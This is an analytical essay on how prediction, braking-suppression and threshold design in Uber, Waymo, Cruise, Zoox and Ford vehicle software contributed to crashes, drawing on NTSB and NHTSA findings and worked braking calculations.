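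The missing crossing goal is harder to call an oversight, because Uber knew that people crossed midblock and its software had no such goal to assign them. Uber trained its operators on a closed track with motorised dummies and taught them to look out for people crossing away from crosswalks. Operators, including the one in the Tempe car, told NTSB investigators that they routinely encountered such people while the cars were driving themselves, although the board wrote only "occasionally" in its own analysis. When the city of Tempe counted people on a 500-foot stretch around the crash site for a day in June 2018, it found 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists. A nearby musical event probably inflated the figures, and the count does not show how many crossed the road. In practice, Uber was relying on the operator to respond when the software misjudged someone crossing midblock.

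By the night of the crash, Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, yet Uber had not fixed the problem. Part of the reason may be that things in a lane usually move in the lane's direction. For a car or bicycle travelling normally, the lane-following goal gives roughly the right path even if the software has just discarded the object's history. Discarding the history does serious harm only when an object is moving across the lanes and its label keeps changing. Even then, an attentive operator would usually brake first and the trip would end safely.

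Statistics give another reason for caution. Uber's records list 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and none involved a test car hitting a pedestrian. But if an event has not happened in n independent trials, we can say with 95% confidence only that its rate is below about 3/n. For 50,000 trips, that limit is roughly one in 17,000. Those trips tested the software and the operator together, so they are even weaker evidence of what the software would have done alone.

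### Uber's repair and its own simulation

After the crash, Uber made two changes to path prediction. The software now keeps an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and it can assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. Together these changes address all three weaknesses in the old rules, if keeping the earlier positions also lets the software predict movement for an object labelled "other". The NTSB's description suggests that it does, since the new software uses previous locations for tracked objects in general.

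NTSB investigators asked what difference the technical changes would have made in Tempe. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, the division that had built the car, ran a simulation itself, feeding the sensor data from the crash into a September 2018 version of the software. According to Uber, the new software correctly labelled Herzberg a pedestrian when she was about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It then predicted that she would cross into the car's path, began braking more than 4 seconds before impact, and avoided the collision.

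The braking part of that claim is plausible. Four seconds before impact, the car was travelling at about 20 metres per second, roughly 76 metres from the point of impact. Stopping in that distance takes a deceleration of 20² ÷ (2 × 76), or about 2.6 metres per second squared. Uber's limit at the time of the crash was 7, so a correct prediction at that point would have made an emergency stop unnecessary.

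The simulation is weaker evidence that the repair to path prediction would have saved her. Uber was testing its own product on a case that its engineers had been studying for months. NTSB investigators noted in the docket report that the September software also contained other changes. Most importantly, it classified her correctly 4.5 seconds before impact. If that label then held, the software did not need to keep a history across changes of label, so the simulation hardly tested the repair. A more informative experiment would have changed only the history rule, kept the old unstable labels, and recorded when the car braked. Neither NTSB account of the simulation mentions such a run.

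### Waymo's towed pickup

Prediction can also fail when there is no sign of unstable classification. On 11 December 2023, a Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix came up behind a pickup truck that was being towed backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was driving in the centre turn lane, but the pickup stuck out into the Waymo's lane, and the front left of the Waymo hit it. The tow truck carried on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Neither Waymo had riders, the relative speeds were low, and nobody was hurt.

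Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), filed that February, covers 444 automated driving systems. According to the report, the software could mispredict the motion of a towed vehicle that stayed at an angle to the tow truck instead of following directly behind it. The report leaves the field for the cause blank, but Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the error to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles.

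Waymo's software seems to have relied too heavily on which way the pickup was pointing. Orientation is another excellent proxy, since nearly every vehicle goes where it points, but a towed pickup goes where the tow truck goes. If the Waymo had been tracking the pickup for a few seconds, extending its recent movement would probably have given a better prediction. In Tempe the software discarded the record of recent movement, whereas in Phoenix it may have had that record and given it too little weight. This explanation of the Phoenix crash is an inference, and so is any claim about where the error originated. If Waymo had trained the predictor on traffic with almost no backward-facing pickups, more examples might have fixed the problem, which would make it a limit of ability. If an engineer had written a rule that vehicles travel the way they face, the problem was a mismatch between what the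 system was designed to do and what Waymo intended.

The second collision is informative because both Waymos had the same flaw and made the same wrong prediction minutes apart. If a human driver had hit the pickup, we would have learned little about the next driver. Waymo began installing a fix on 20 December and finished on 12 January. Its fleet has since grown about tenfold. Two recalls in November 2026, for unrelated faults, covered all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

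Software can also cause a crash for nearly the opposite reason, by relying too much on an object's past. In March 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco ran into the back of an articulated bus. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the car saw both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop, but the rear section then hid the front one. When the bus slowed down, the software inferred that the hidden front was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it. The car braked too late, even though the rear of the bus was in plain view and slowing.

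Engineers have a standard way to balance old evidence against new, the Kalman filter. For a single quantity, such as an object's speed, it works like this:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (new reading − old estimate), where K = P / (P + R)

P is the variance (uncertainty) of the old estimate, and R is the variance of the new reading. K is close to 1 when the old estimate is very uncertain, so the new reading replaces it, and close to 0 when the old estimate is very certain, so the new reading has little effect. Uber's reset was equivalent to making P infinite whenever the label changed, even though a new label is little evidence that the earlier positions were wrong. Cruise's software behaved as if P were far too small for a part of the bus that was no longer in view. This is a textbook formula, and neither company has said that its code worked this way.

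Software can also be too certain about what another driver will do. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled the software on 270 vehicles after an empty robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas in April 2025. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes a vehicle that creeps out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stops. At speeds above 40 mph, the software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the vehicle would keep going, and plan a path that left too little time to respond if the vehicle stopped.

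## Action suppression: why the Uber test car did not brake

The Uber test car's software did not detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 metres from Elaine Herzberg and travelling at 43 mph. For the next second, the car did nothing to avoid her. It slowed by another 2.7 mph, but apparently only because it was already slowing for a planned right turn. Uber's engineers had written this delay into the car's emergency rules to prevent hard braking for false alarms, and they relied on the operator to respond to real hazards.

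### The rules as a procedure

The NTSB's docket report describes the rules precisely enough to set them out as steps:

1. Calculate the braking needed to avoid a collision. If it takes no more than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²) of deceleration and 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³) of jerk, brake.
2. If it takes more than either limit, treat the situation as an emergency and withhold the braking for one second, without alerting the operator. Use the second to check whether the hazard is real and to look for another path.
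3. If the hazard is still there after a second and the operator has not taken over, check again whether braking within the limits would avoid the collision. If so, brake as hard as the limits allow.
4. If not, sound an alert and slow down gradually. Do not brake to the limit merely to make the collision less severe.

The first limit, 7 m/s² or about 0.71 g, is hard braking, though less than the car could manage. Police tests at the crash site put its average at 0.92 g. The jerk limit is more restrictive than it looks. At 5 m/s³, the brakes take 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to build up to the permitted maximum. For a car travelling at 45 mph, or 20.1 metres per second, the stopping distance works out like this:

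distance while the braking builds up = 20.1 × 1.4 − (5 × 1.4³) ÷ 6 ≈ 26 metres

speed at the end of the build-up = 20.1 − (5 × 1.4²) ÷ 2 ≈ 15.2 metres per second

distance from there to a stop = 15.2² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 16.5 metres

The total stopping distance is about 42 metres, which the car covers in 2.1 seconds at full speed. A stationary obstacle in the lane was an emergency if the software recognised it less than 2.1 seconds before the car would reach it. Without the jerk limit, the car could have stopped in 29 metres, and the cut-off would have been 1.4 seconds. By requiring braking to start gently, Uber made more situations count as emergencies, in which the car would not brake.

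In effect, the four steps also mean that the car never brakes hard for a real obstacle that stays where it is. Suppose the software recognises a stalled car 40 metres ahead, when the test car is slightly too close to stop within the limits, so it waits. A second later the stalled car is 20 metres away, and the test car would have to brake even harder to stop in time. Step 3 can lead to hard braking only if the situation has improved during the pause, for example because the obstacle has moved or the test car has slowed for some other reason. Uber's engineers may not have noticed this, since they wrote a step for braking after the pause and presumably expected the car to use it.

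### The last 1.2 seconds

In Tempe, the car could not avoid the collision within the limits, so the pause began. When it ended, the car was less than 4 metres from Herzberg and travelling at 40.5 mph. Braking within the limits still could not prevent the collision, so the software sounded the alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and it is unclear from the log whether the slowdown had started by then. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

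The rough estimates below, based on the logged speeds, show how fast the car would have been going at the same spot if it had braked as soon as it detected the emergency. They account for the gentle braking already under way for the turn, about 1 m/s², and cap the deceleration at Uber's 7 m/s².

| Response at 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at the point of impact | Energy compared with the actual impact |
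|---|---|---|
| What the car did | 39 mph | 100% |
| Immediate braking, jerk limit of 5 m/s³ | about 31 mph | 63% |
| Immediate braking, jerk limit of 20 m/s³ (adopted after the crash) | about 22 mph | 32% |
| Full 7 m/s² at once | about 18 mph | 21% |

On these figures, withholding the brakes added about 8 mph to the impact speed, and the jerk limit added another 13. Their shares of the actual impact energy are closer, at 37% and 42%. The result depends on the starting point. A car holding a steady 43 mph would have had to build up its braking from nothing, and under the old jerk limit it would still have been doing about 35 mph at impact. Assuming a steady speed therefore understates the effect of the pause.

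Removing the pause alone would not have been enough. The car could not have stopped within its braking limits, so the software would have gone straight to step 4, sounding the alert and slowing gradually. Allowing hard braking after the pause to soften the impact would not have helped much either. With under 4 metres left, even instant braking at 7 m/s² would have cut the speed only to about 37 mph. Either rule was enough to keep the car from braking usefully, so Uber had to drop both.

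The collision was "unavoidable" only under the limits Uber had set on braking. At the 0.92 g that police measured, a car doing 43 mph stops in about 21 metres if the brakes reach full force at once, and this one had 22. With a more realistic build-up of 20 m/s³, the car would probably still have hit the pedestrian at about 13 mph. The NTSB's estimate that a driver had to brake fully about two seconds before impact to stop in time is about a second too early. It seems to assume that the car would keep moving at full speed for the 2.1 seconds it needs to stop, but a braking car covers only about half that distance.

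In the last two rows of the table, the car would have arrived 0.3 to 0.4 seconds later than it did, giving Herzberg time to walk about half a metre further. She was walking to the car's right, and the damage was slightly right of centre, so she might have been struck near the corner of the car or, with luck, have got clear.

An early outside estimate falls within the same range. NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, published two months after the crash, put the detection of the emergency at 1.3 seconds before impact and the braking threshold at 6.5 m/s², figures that the board later revised. In UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn’t Set to Stop*, Dr. Humphreys calculated that the car could have slowed from 43 to 24 mph, which matches braking at 6.5 m/s² for 1.3 seconds. The calculation leaves out both the time that brakes take to build up and the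 extra braking time that a car gains by slowing down, but these two errors partly cancel.

### Uber's case for waiting

Uber told investigators that it had introduced action suppression because it was worried that the car might make "unnecessary extreme maneuvers" if the software detected a hazard that did not exist. The worry was reasonable, because a car that brakes hard on a clear road endangers whoever is behind it. According to the NTSB, 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in Uber's records involved another vehicle running into the back of a test car, though the board does not say how many of those followed sudden braking. Templeton's *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* (2018) makes the same point about drivers who follow too closely, and infers that Uber's system was braking in emergencies too often to be usable.

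An emergency detected this late may also be especially likely to be false. If the software works well, it detects nearly all real obstacles from far away, and the car adjusts long before it needs to brake hard. Most of what suddenly appears 20 metres ahead on an empty road will then be exhaust, a plastic bag or a sensor error. An anonymous commenter makes roughly this argument under Templeton's post *Early leaks and reports on Uber weren't too long on the truth*, and concludes that a car should sometimes wait 0.1 to 0.3 seconds to double-check, but that a full second is far too long.

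In Tempe, even the shorter wait of 0.3 seconds would have raised the estimated speed at impact from 22 to 29 mph under the later jerk limit. The argument also didn't apply to Herzberg, since the software had been tracking something in her position for more than four seconds. The commenter makes an exception for such cases, saying that a car passing a bicycle or an unknown object in the next lane should be ready to respond at once if either moves into its path. Uber's software paused in every emergency, however long it had been tracking the object.

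According to the NTSB, Uber's software predicted the wrong path for Herzberg until the last 1.2 seconds, then withheld braking as it would have done for any emergency, real or false. It never dismissed her as harmless debris, although some early reports suggested it had. In May 2018, Fox Business' *Uber self-driving car accident caused by software flaw* repeated a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the software had detected the pedestrian and decided that the car didn't need to react. Executives reportedly believed that the company had tuned the software too far towards ignoring objects such as plastic bags.

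Uber's rules make the most sense on the assumption that the operator was watching the road. An attentive operator who sees a pedestrian ahead will brake, so a second of inaction is fairly good evidence that there is nothing to brake for. Preventing the car from braking hard at that point puts the operator's judgment ahead of unreliable software. According to a 2018 investigation by Business Insider, the engineers who turned off the car's hard braking reasoned similarly that if a threat were real, the operator would already have taken over. That would explain why the car was meant to brake only gently even if it still detected the hazard after a second of checking. But the reasoning holds only if the operator is paying attention, because an operator who is looking at a phone may not brake even when there is a pedestrian ahead.

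The NTSB accepted part of Uber's reasoning. It wrote that briefly suppressing a planned manoeuvre "may be reasonable from a technical perspective", because a system under development will make mistakes. It objected to combining the pause with a decision not to brake when braking could lessen a crash but not prevent it, and found that this decision had increased the risk of testing on public roads. That seems right. Concern about false alarms is a reason to check first, but a much weaker reason to withhold braking once the check has failed to rule out the hazard, because any reduction in impact speed helps the person in front of the car if the hazard is real.

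The risk of being hit from behind could also have justified a narrower rule. Templeton suggests that a car should require more certainty before braking hard when another vehicle is close behind than when the road behind is empty. Uber's cars had two radars and two cameras facing backwards, so they had the equipment to detect a vehicle close behind.

The missing alert is harder to explain. Templeton could think of no good reason for a prototype not to sound a warning when it detects a probable obstacle. One possible reason is that frequent false warnings would have taught operators to ignore them. In Tempe, a warning at the start of the pause would probably have come too late, because the operator looked up about a second before impact and barely had time to touch the wheel. But for a hazard recognised two seconds before impact, the silent pause used up half the time in which a warning could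 have helped.

### The smoother ride

Some people inside Uber had another explanation. Business Insider spoke to seven current and former employees of the self-driving unit and reviewed internal emails. It reported that a product team member sent out a document in November 2017 that asked engineers to think about "rider-experience metrics" and allowed only one "bad experience" per ride in a big year-end demonstration. Managers also wanted to impress Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, with a demonstration ride because they feared he would cancel the project. Two days after the document went out, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard in an emergency. A few weeks later they restored more of its ability to swerve, but not the hard braking.

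The timing is suggestive, but the email gave a safety reason. The engineers wrote that emergency actions carried "real-world risk" if the operator did not take over in time and other drivers were not paying attention. Uber later gave the NTSB a similar explanation. The employees who said comfort played a part were anonymous, and some were plainly angry with their managers. Safety and comfort could both have been motives, since a car that brakes less often for obstacles that aren't there is less likely to be hit from behind and more comfortable to ride in.

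The email is useful evidence of what Uber's engineers intended because they wrote it about four months before the crash. If the decision it describes led to action suppression, as seems likely, the engineers knew and accepted that the car would not brake hard in an emergency, so the general pattern was deliberate. By the standard used earlier for thresholds, there was then a mismatch between design and intention only if they had misjudged the trade-off, most likely in judging how reliably one person would watch the road.

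Uber may also have misjudged how often the alarms were false. Each time action suppression began, the software spent a second checking the hazard, so Uber could have used its logs to count how many emergencies disappeared within that second. The NTSB reports no such count. Without one, outsiders cannot tell how much danger from needless braking Uber avoided by accepting the risk of a one-second delay.

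### The Volvo's own brakes

Volvo had fitted the XC90 with a second system, City Safety, that could have braked for Herzberg, but Uber had arranged for it to shut down whenever Uber's software took control. When a person was driving, City Safety worked normally, warning the driver of an imminent collision and applying automatic emergency braking (AEB) if the driver did not respond. It could detect pedestrians and cyclists as well as vehicles.

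Uber and Volvo both gave the NTSB two technical reasons for switching off Volvo's City Safety. Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. The brake module also had no way to prioritize commands if both systems tried to brake at once. These were real engineering problems, and conflicting brake commands could be dangerous. But Uber's software, unlike City Safety, would not brake to lessen a crash it could not prevent.

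Volvo later simulated what City Safety would have done in 20 versions of the approach, varying Herzberg's walking speed and the angle at which she crossed. The simulated system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before. With no response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 versions, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at under 10 mph.

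The simulated AEB began braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software detected an emergency. The car would travel about 4 metres in that time, so the earlier start helped, but it does not explain most of the difference between a collision at 39 mph and, usually, no collision. Uber's software detected the danger very late, but maximum braking from that point would still have had a good chance of saving the pedestrian.

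Volvo had an interest in the result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The outcome looks slightly better than City Safety's specifications would allow. According to the NTSB, the system worked for pedestrians at up to 43 mph and could take at most 28 mph off the car's speed before impact. In the simulation, the car was going marginally faster than 43 mph when braking began and slowed to under 10 mph, a drop of more than 33 mph. The published limits may be conservative.

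Physical tests support the general conclusion, though not the exact numbers. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a 2017 XC90 and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. In earlier tests by the European New Car Assessment Programme, a Volvo S90 saloon with the same generation of equipment avoided a crossing adult at speeds of up to 37 mph. David Zuby, chief research officer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US group funded by insurers, was more cautious. He told Claims Journal (2018) it was "possible" that Herzberg would not have died if the system had been able to intervene.

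### Uber's repairs

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and started again in December 2018. By then it had removed action suppression. According to the NTSB, it first shortened the pause and tested the effect, then dropped the pause. The car would now brake to its limit even when that could only make a crash less severe. Uber also raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³, which cut the time needed to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s² from 1.4 seconds to about a third of a second.

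City Safety now stayed on while Uber's software was driving. Uber had moved its own radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on a way to decide which system's braking command should take priority. Within nine months, the companies had solved both problems that had kept City Safety off.

When investigators asked whether the car now braked for more false alarms, Uber said that it did not. This is encouraging but weak evidence that Uber could have done without the pause in Tempe. Uber was now testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. At that speed and with the new jerk limit, the car can stop in about 11 metres, so only a phantom within that distance counts as an emergency. Under the old rules at 45 mph, the distance was 42 metres. Uber had also changed other parts of the software, which may have reduced the number of phantoms. To test its original worry,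 Uber would have had to run the repaired car at the speeds it had used in Tempe.

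## False alarms against missed hazards: Ford's driver assistance and stationary cars

Designers of automatic braking systems must choose how likely a hazard has to be before the car brakes for it. Uber added a one-second pause and relied on a paid operator. Carmakers face the same choice in cars driven by ordinary customers. In each of the two BlueCruise crashes of 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E drove into a stationary car at more than 70 mph without braking. Ford had designed its software to require strong evidence of a stationary object before braking at that speed, because it was worried about cars braking when there was no hazard.

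### The threshold for braking

Let p be the probability that a detected object is a real hazard, C_F the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a missed hazard. If the car brakes, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_F, because braking is a mistake only when the object is harmless. If the car carries on, the expected cost is p × C_M. Braking is the better choice when

p × C_M > (1 − p) × C_F, which means p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

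Only the ratio of the two costs matters.

| Cost of a missed hazard, if a false alarm costs 1 | Brake when p exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1/9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 |

A threshold of 0.9 would therefore imply that a false alarm is nine times as bad as a missed hazard. Hardly anyone believes that braking needlessly is worse than hitting a stopped car at 70 mph. With more reasonable weights, the formula seems to require braking at the slightest suspicion. But the formula applies to a single decision, made with a reliable probability and nobody else to help. None of these conditions holds for a real car, so a high threshold doesn't show that its designers put a low value on life.

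The software's confidence score may not be a true probability. Scores are well calibrated if, for example, nine in ten objects that score 0.9 are real hazards. That is hard to achieve for stopped cars on highways because they are so rare. If a car passes 10,000 harmless signs, bridges and barriers for every stopped car in its lane, a detector that flags 99% of the stopped cars and 1% of the harmless objects will raise about 100 false alarms for each stopped car it flags. A flagged object then has only about a 1% chance of being a stopped car. Requiring a much higher score may raise that chance to only 10%.

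The software also repeats its check many times a second. At ten checks a second, or 36,000 an hour, a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm per check would make the car brake needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving. Drivers who tire of frequent false alarms switch the system off. Mach-E owners could turn off AEB, but it came back on the next time they started the car.

A car that doesn't brake at one check can check again a tenth of a second later, so it hasn't necessarily missed the hazard. At 72 mph, a car that brakes at 1 g after a delay of 0.2 seconds needs about 59 metres to stop. If it detects something 150 metres ahead, it can gather evidence for almost three seconds and still stop in time. Waiting adds very little risk at first but becomes dangerous as the car gets closer, so a sensible threshold for braking would start high and fall with distance.

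The assumption about the driver probably affects the threshold most. If the driver deals with a hazard that the software misses, the miss does no harm. Suppose a crash is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. A designer could still justify a threshold of 0.9 by assuming that drivers catch all but one in 9,000 of the hazards the software misses. If the driver is looking at a screen and will catch none of them, the right threshold is about 0.001.

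### How Ford's cars treated stationary vehicles

BlueCruise combines lane centring with adaptive cruise control (ACC), which holds a set speed and slows for traffic ahead. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) works alongside them as a last resort. According to the NTSB, ACC and AEB both tended not to respond to stationary vehicles, though in different ways.

Ford designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow down for a stationary vehicle when the car was traveling above 65 mph. It defined a stationary vehicle as one that the sensors had never registered as moving. Automotive Dive, citing NHTSA, puts the cut-off at 62 mph. Both cars that crashed were going faster than 65 mph.

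Radar's strengths and weaknesses help explain the rule. Radar measures an object's speed accurately but has trouble telling stationary objects apart. When a car is travelling at 72 mph, a stopped car, a road sign and an overpass all approach it at 72 mph. At 150 metres a traffic lane is less than one and a half degrees wide, so a small error in direction can make a bridge support appear to be in the car's path. A vehicle that radar has tracked at 60 mph before it stops is much easier to identify, because its earlier movement shows that it isn't a fixed structure.

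AEB had no such cut-off. The software scored its confidence in the combined radar and camera data from 0 to 5, and AEB braked only at 5. Nobody has published what probability a 5 corresponds to, so the score can't be put into the formula.

If no amount of evidence is enough for ACC to respond to a stationary vehicle, its threshold is effectively 1. That makes sense only if a miss by ACC does no harm because something else will catch the hazard. Ford's stated reason was that false detections become more common at long range, but in the formula that lowers p and leaves the threshold unchanged. If the scores were reliable, Ford could have let ACC respond to the few stationary vehicles it had identified clearly, even at 75 mph. The fixed cut-off suggests that Ford did not trust the scores at that distance, though this is an inference.

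Ford representatives told the NTSB that they would not expect current radar-and-camera AEB to reach the confidence needed to brake for a stationary vehicle at night and at high speed, as in the two crashes. If ACC also did not respond to the vehicle, it was left to the driver to avoid a collision. Ford nonetheless allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph, and BlueCruise with hands on the wheel at up to 113 mph.

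Drivers could not have learned this from the owner's manual. Ford warned there that ACC "is not a crash warning or avoidance system" but did not mention that above 65 mph ACC would ignore a stationary vehicle. Ford gave the car's top speed as the upper limit for AEB to detect vehicles, moving or stationary, and cautioned that detection might be poor at night if a vehicle had no tail lights on. A careful reader could easily have concluded that the car would brake for a stopped vehicle with its lights on. Still, a more explicit manual might not have prevented either crash. The NTSB did not think unfamiliarity with the system had played a part, and doubted that asking drivers to keep such limits in mind was an effective safety strategy.

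### San Antonio and Philadelphia

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the centre lane. The Honda's driver died. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda had been in the Ford driver's line of sight for about 12 seconds. A driver some way ahead had changed lanes quickly to avoid it. The Ford's driver spent about four of the last five seconds before the crash looking at the navigation screen.

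The Ford's AEB was switched on but never requested braking. The module that should have logged the sensors' detections recorded nothing, possibly because the crash cut off its power, so investigators could not tell whether the sensors had detected the Honda. Under Ford's rule, even a perfect detection would not have made ACC slow down unless the sensors had at some point registered the Honda as moving, which is very unlikely.

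Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E was travelling at about 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. It hit a Hyundai Elantra whose driver had stopped behind a disabled Toyota Prius to help. The drivers of the Hyundai and the Toyota both died. The NTSB found that alcohol had impaired the Ford's driver, who was also probably using a phone. This time the module worked and logged the combined radar and camera data for the last two seconds.

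| Seconds before impact | Vehicle detected ahead | Confidence (AEB needed 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 to 1.8 | Moving, 71 metres ahead and to the right | 0 |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | None | 0 |
| 0.4 | Stationary, 15 metres ahead | 0 |
| 0.2 | Stationary, 8 metres ahead | 0 |

The moving vehicle was probably a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the stopped cars. Two seconds before impact, the Elantra was about 64 metres from the Ford, slightly closer than the Genesis, and full braking at that point would have stopped the Ford just in time. The module logs only the vehicle the software identifies as directly ahead in its lane, so the sensors may have picked up some sign of the Elantra earlier.

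AEB needed a confidence of 5, but the score was 0, so lowering the threshold would not have triggered braking. Even if AEB had braked at 1 g from the moment of detection, with the same 0.2-second delay, the Ford would still have hit the Elantra at about 65 mph. Forward collision warning, which sounds a chime and needs no minimum confidence, also came too late because the software requested it only within the last 0.2 seconds. To stop in time, the car would have had to identify the Elantra nearly 1.5 seconds sooner.

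It is less clear why it didn't. The camera system had detected no threat, and the NTSB thinks the late detection most likely came from radar alone. The NTSB adds that manufacturers may delay or withhold emergency braking for a stationary object that only the radar has detected. The log fits two explanations. Ford's software may have been discarding weak radar signals until the camera confirmed them, in which case Ford's caution about false alarms had taken effect long before the final score. Or neither sensor may have produced a usable signal in the dark, in which case the system was unable to detect the car sooner.

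### Ford's case about phantom braking

When a car brakes for something that isn't there, drivers call it phantom braking. Ford told the NTSB that it designed the ACC rule to prevent this, because the software can mistake signs, overpasses and bridge supports for stopped vehicles, and sudden braking affects the traffic around the car.

Braking for a false alarm on a highway can cause a rear-end collision, but it is much less dangerous if the software quickly corrects the error than if the car stops. Suppose a second car is following one second behind at 70 mph, a gap of about 31 metres, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. The second car covers 47 metres before it starts to brake. If the first car brakes to a stop, and both brake equally hard, the second car will hit it. If the first car brakes at 1 g for only one second and then holds its speed, the second driver can slow to match it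 with about 17 metres to spare.

NHTSA treats false braking itself as a possible safety defect. In February 2022 it opened investigations into unexpected braking in Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y and in Honda's CR-V and Accord. Some Honda owners had reported collisions with minor injuries. Such complaints show that phantom braking can hurt people, but not how often it does, and better figures seem to be scarce. NHTSA's November 2026 press release, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, asks the public and the industry for data on false-positive braking and the risks of unexpected braking, without which designers have to guess at C_F.

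Ford also told the NTSB that its handling of these risks was "consistent with the industry". The NTSB did not examine how well other radar-and-camera systems of the time could handle a stationary car at night and at highway speed, so it did not test that claim. NHTSA's preliminary results for 2025 model-year cars give Ford some support. They show that AEB still had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speeds and in low light. If cars three years newer than the Mach-E have this trouble, Ford was probably not far behind its competitors in 2022.

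Ford's argument seems stronger for AEB than for ACC. Emergency braking is violent, so it should require strong evidence, but ACC can slow a car gently. A car that eases from 75 to 65 mph over three seconds while its sensors gather more evidence decelerates at only about 1.5 metres per second squared, which rarely endangers anyone behind. Ford could reply that a car that slowed for every overpass would be maddening to drive and that its owner would soon turn ACC off, which may be true but is mainly an argument about convenience. To show that the cut-off made driving safer overall, Ford would need to compare the number of false slowdowns it prevented with the number of stopped cars that drivers failed to notice, and the NTSB reports neither.

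### Whether the system contributed

The NTSB named the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes. It also found that the inability of Ford's partial automation, including AEB, to detect and respond to the Honda contributed to the San Antonio crash. It made no such finding for Philadelphia, where it blamed the driver's speed and the way Ford had combined BlueCruise with the feature that adjusts cruising speed to the posted limit. BlueCruise worked whether or not that feature was on, and drivers could set it to allow 20 mph over the limit.

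In *Safety board recommends changes to Ford BlueCruise after fatal crashes*, however, Noble reports that a Ford spokesperson said the NTSB had "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and called alcohol "a key factor". Ford's position, according to Noble, is also that the investigation had not found the functioning of AEB or the speed-limit feature to be a factor in either crash.

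Ford is right that nothing broke, since the NTSB ruled out mechanical defects in both cars and judged that the crashes were probably beyond what the cars' collision-avoidance systems could handle. But Ford's positions on AEB and the speed feature are hard to reconcile with the board's findings on San Antonio and Philadelphia, respectively, unless "factor" means only a malfunction. The remark about alcohol also doesn't apply equally to both crashes. In San Antonio, police saw no sign that the Ford's driver had been drinking. The driver of the stopped Honda had been, and the NTSB said only that this may have been why the car was there.

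With no sensor log from San Antonio, the NTSB could establish that the car had not responded to the Honda, but not that it had been unable to detect it. The evidence of late detection is much better in Philadelphia, yet the board listed the system's inability as a contributing factor only in San Antonio. It does not explain the difference. One possible reason is that the Philadelphia car was going 27 mph over the limit and the Genesis may have blocked its view, so its sensors had less chance of detecting the stationary car in time.

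The board also did not ask Ford to change the ACC rule. It recommended that BlueCruise require AEB to be on, which would have made no difference in these crashes because neither driver had turned it off. Ford says BlueCruise has required this since version 1.4, but both crashed cars had version 1.0. The NTSB came closest to addressing the rule when it asked the US Department of Transportation to issue guidelines that include maximum speeds for partial automation, based on what the whole system can do.

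NHTSA has been investigating BlueCruise since April 2024. When it moved to a more detailed engineering analysis in January 2025, it counted 32 crashes and 2,004 reports without a crash, but those totals include other Ford vehicles used for comparison. In a June 2025 letter to Ford, NHTSA (2025) put the number of collisions at issue at four, all frontal crashes involving Mach-Es with BlueCruise, two of them fatal. The investigation was still open when the NTSB reported in March 2026.

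On the public evidence, Ford chose the ACC rule deliberately. It knew that its cars would not slow for some stopped vehicles, and it accepted this to avoid phantom braking. Any gap between design and intention most likely lay in Ford's assumptions about drivers. The rule was reasonable for a driver watching the road, but Ford's driver monitoring classed both of these drivers as attentive in the seconds before they crashed.

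### What the tests measured

The Mach-E had done well in the tests that safety organisations used when Ford built it, but all of those tests used speeds well below those of the two crashes. The figures below, from the NTSB, are for a car approaching a stopped vehicle in its lane.

| Test programme | Top speed for AEB |
|---|---|
| NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program | 25 mph |
| Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) | 25 mph |
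| European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) | 50 mph |

NHTSA's programme also tested collision warnings, at up to 45 mph. A car at 72 mph has more than eight times the kinetic energy it has at 25 mph, and more than twice what it has at 50 mph. It also has to identify the obstacle from much farther away, where the sensors are least reliable. A good score at 25 mph is therefore weak evidence that a system will work at highway speeds. The NTSB concluded that the systems' failure in the two crashes was "not unexpected".

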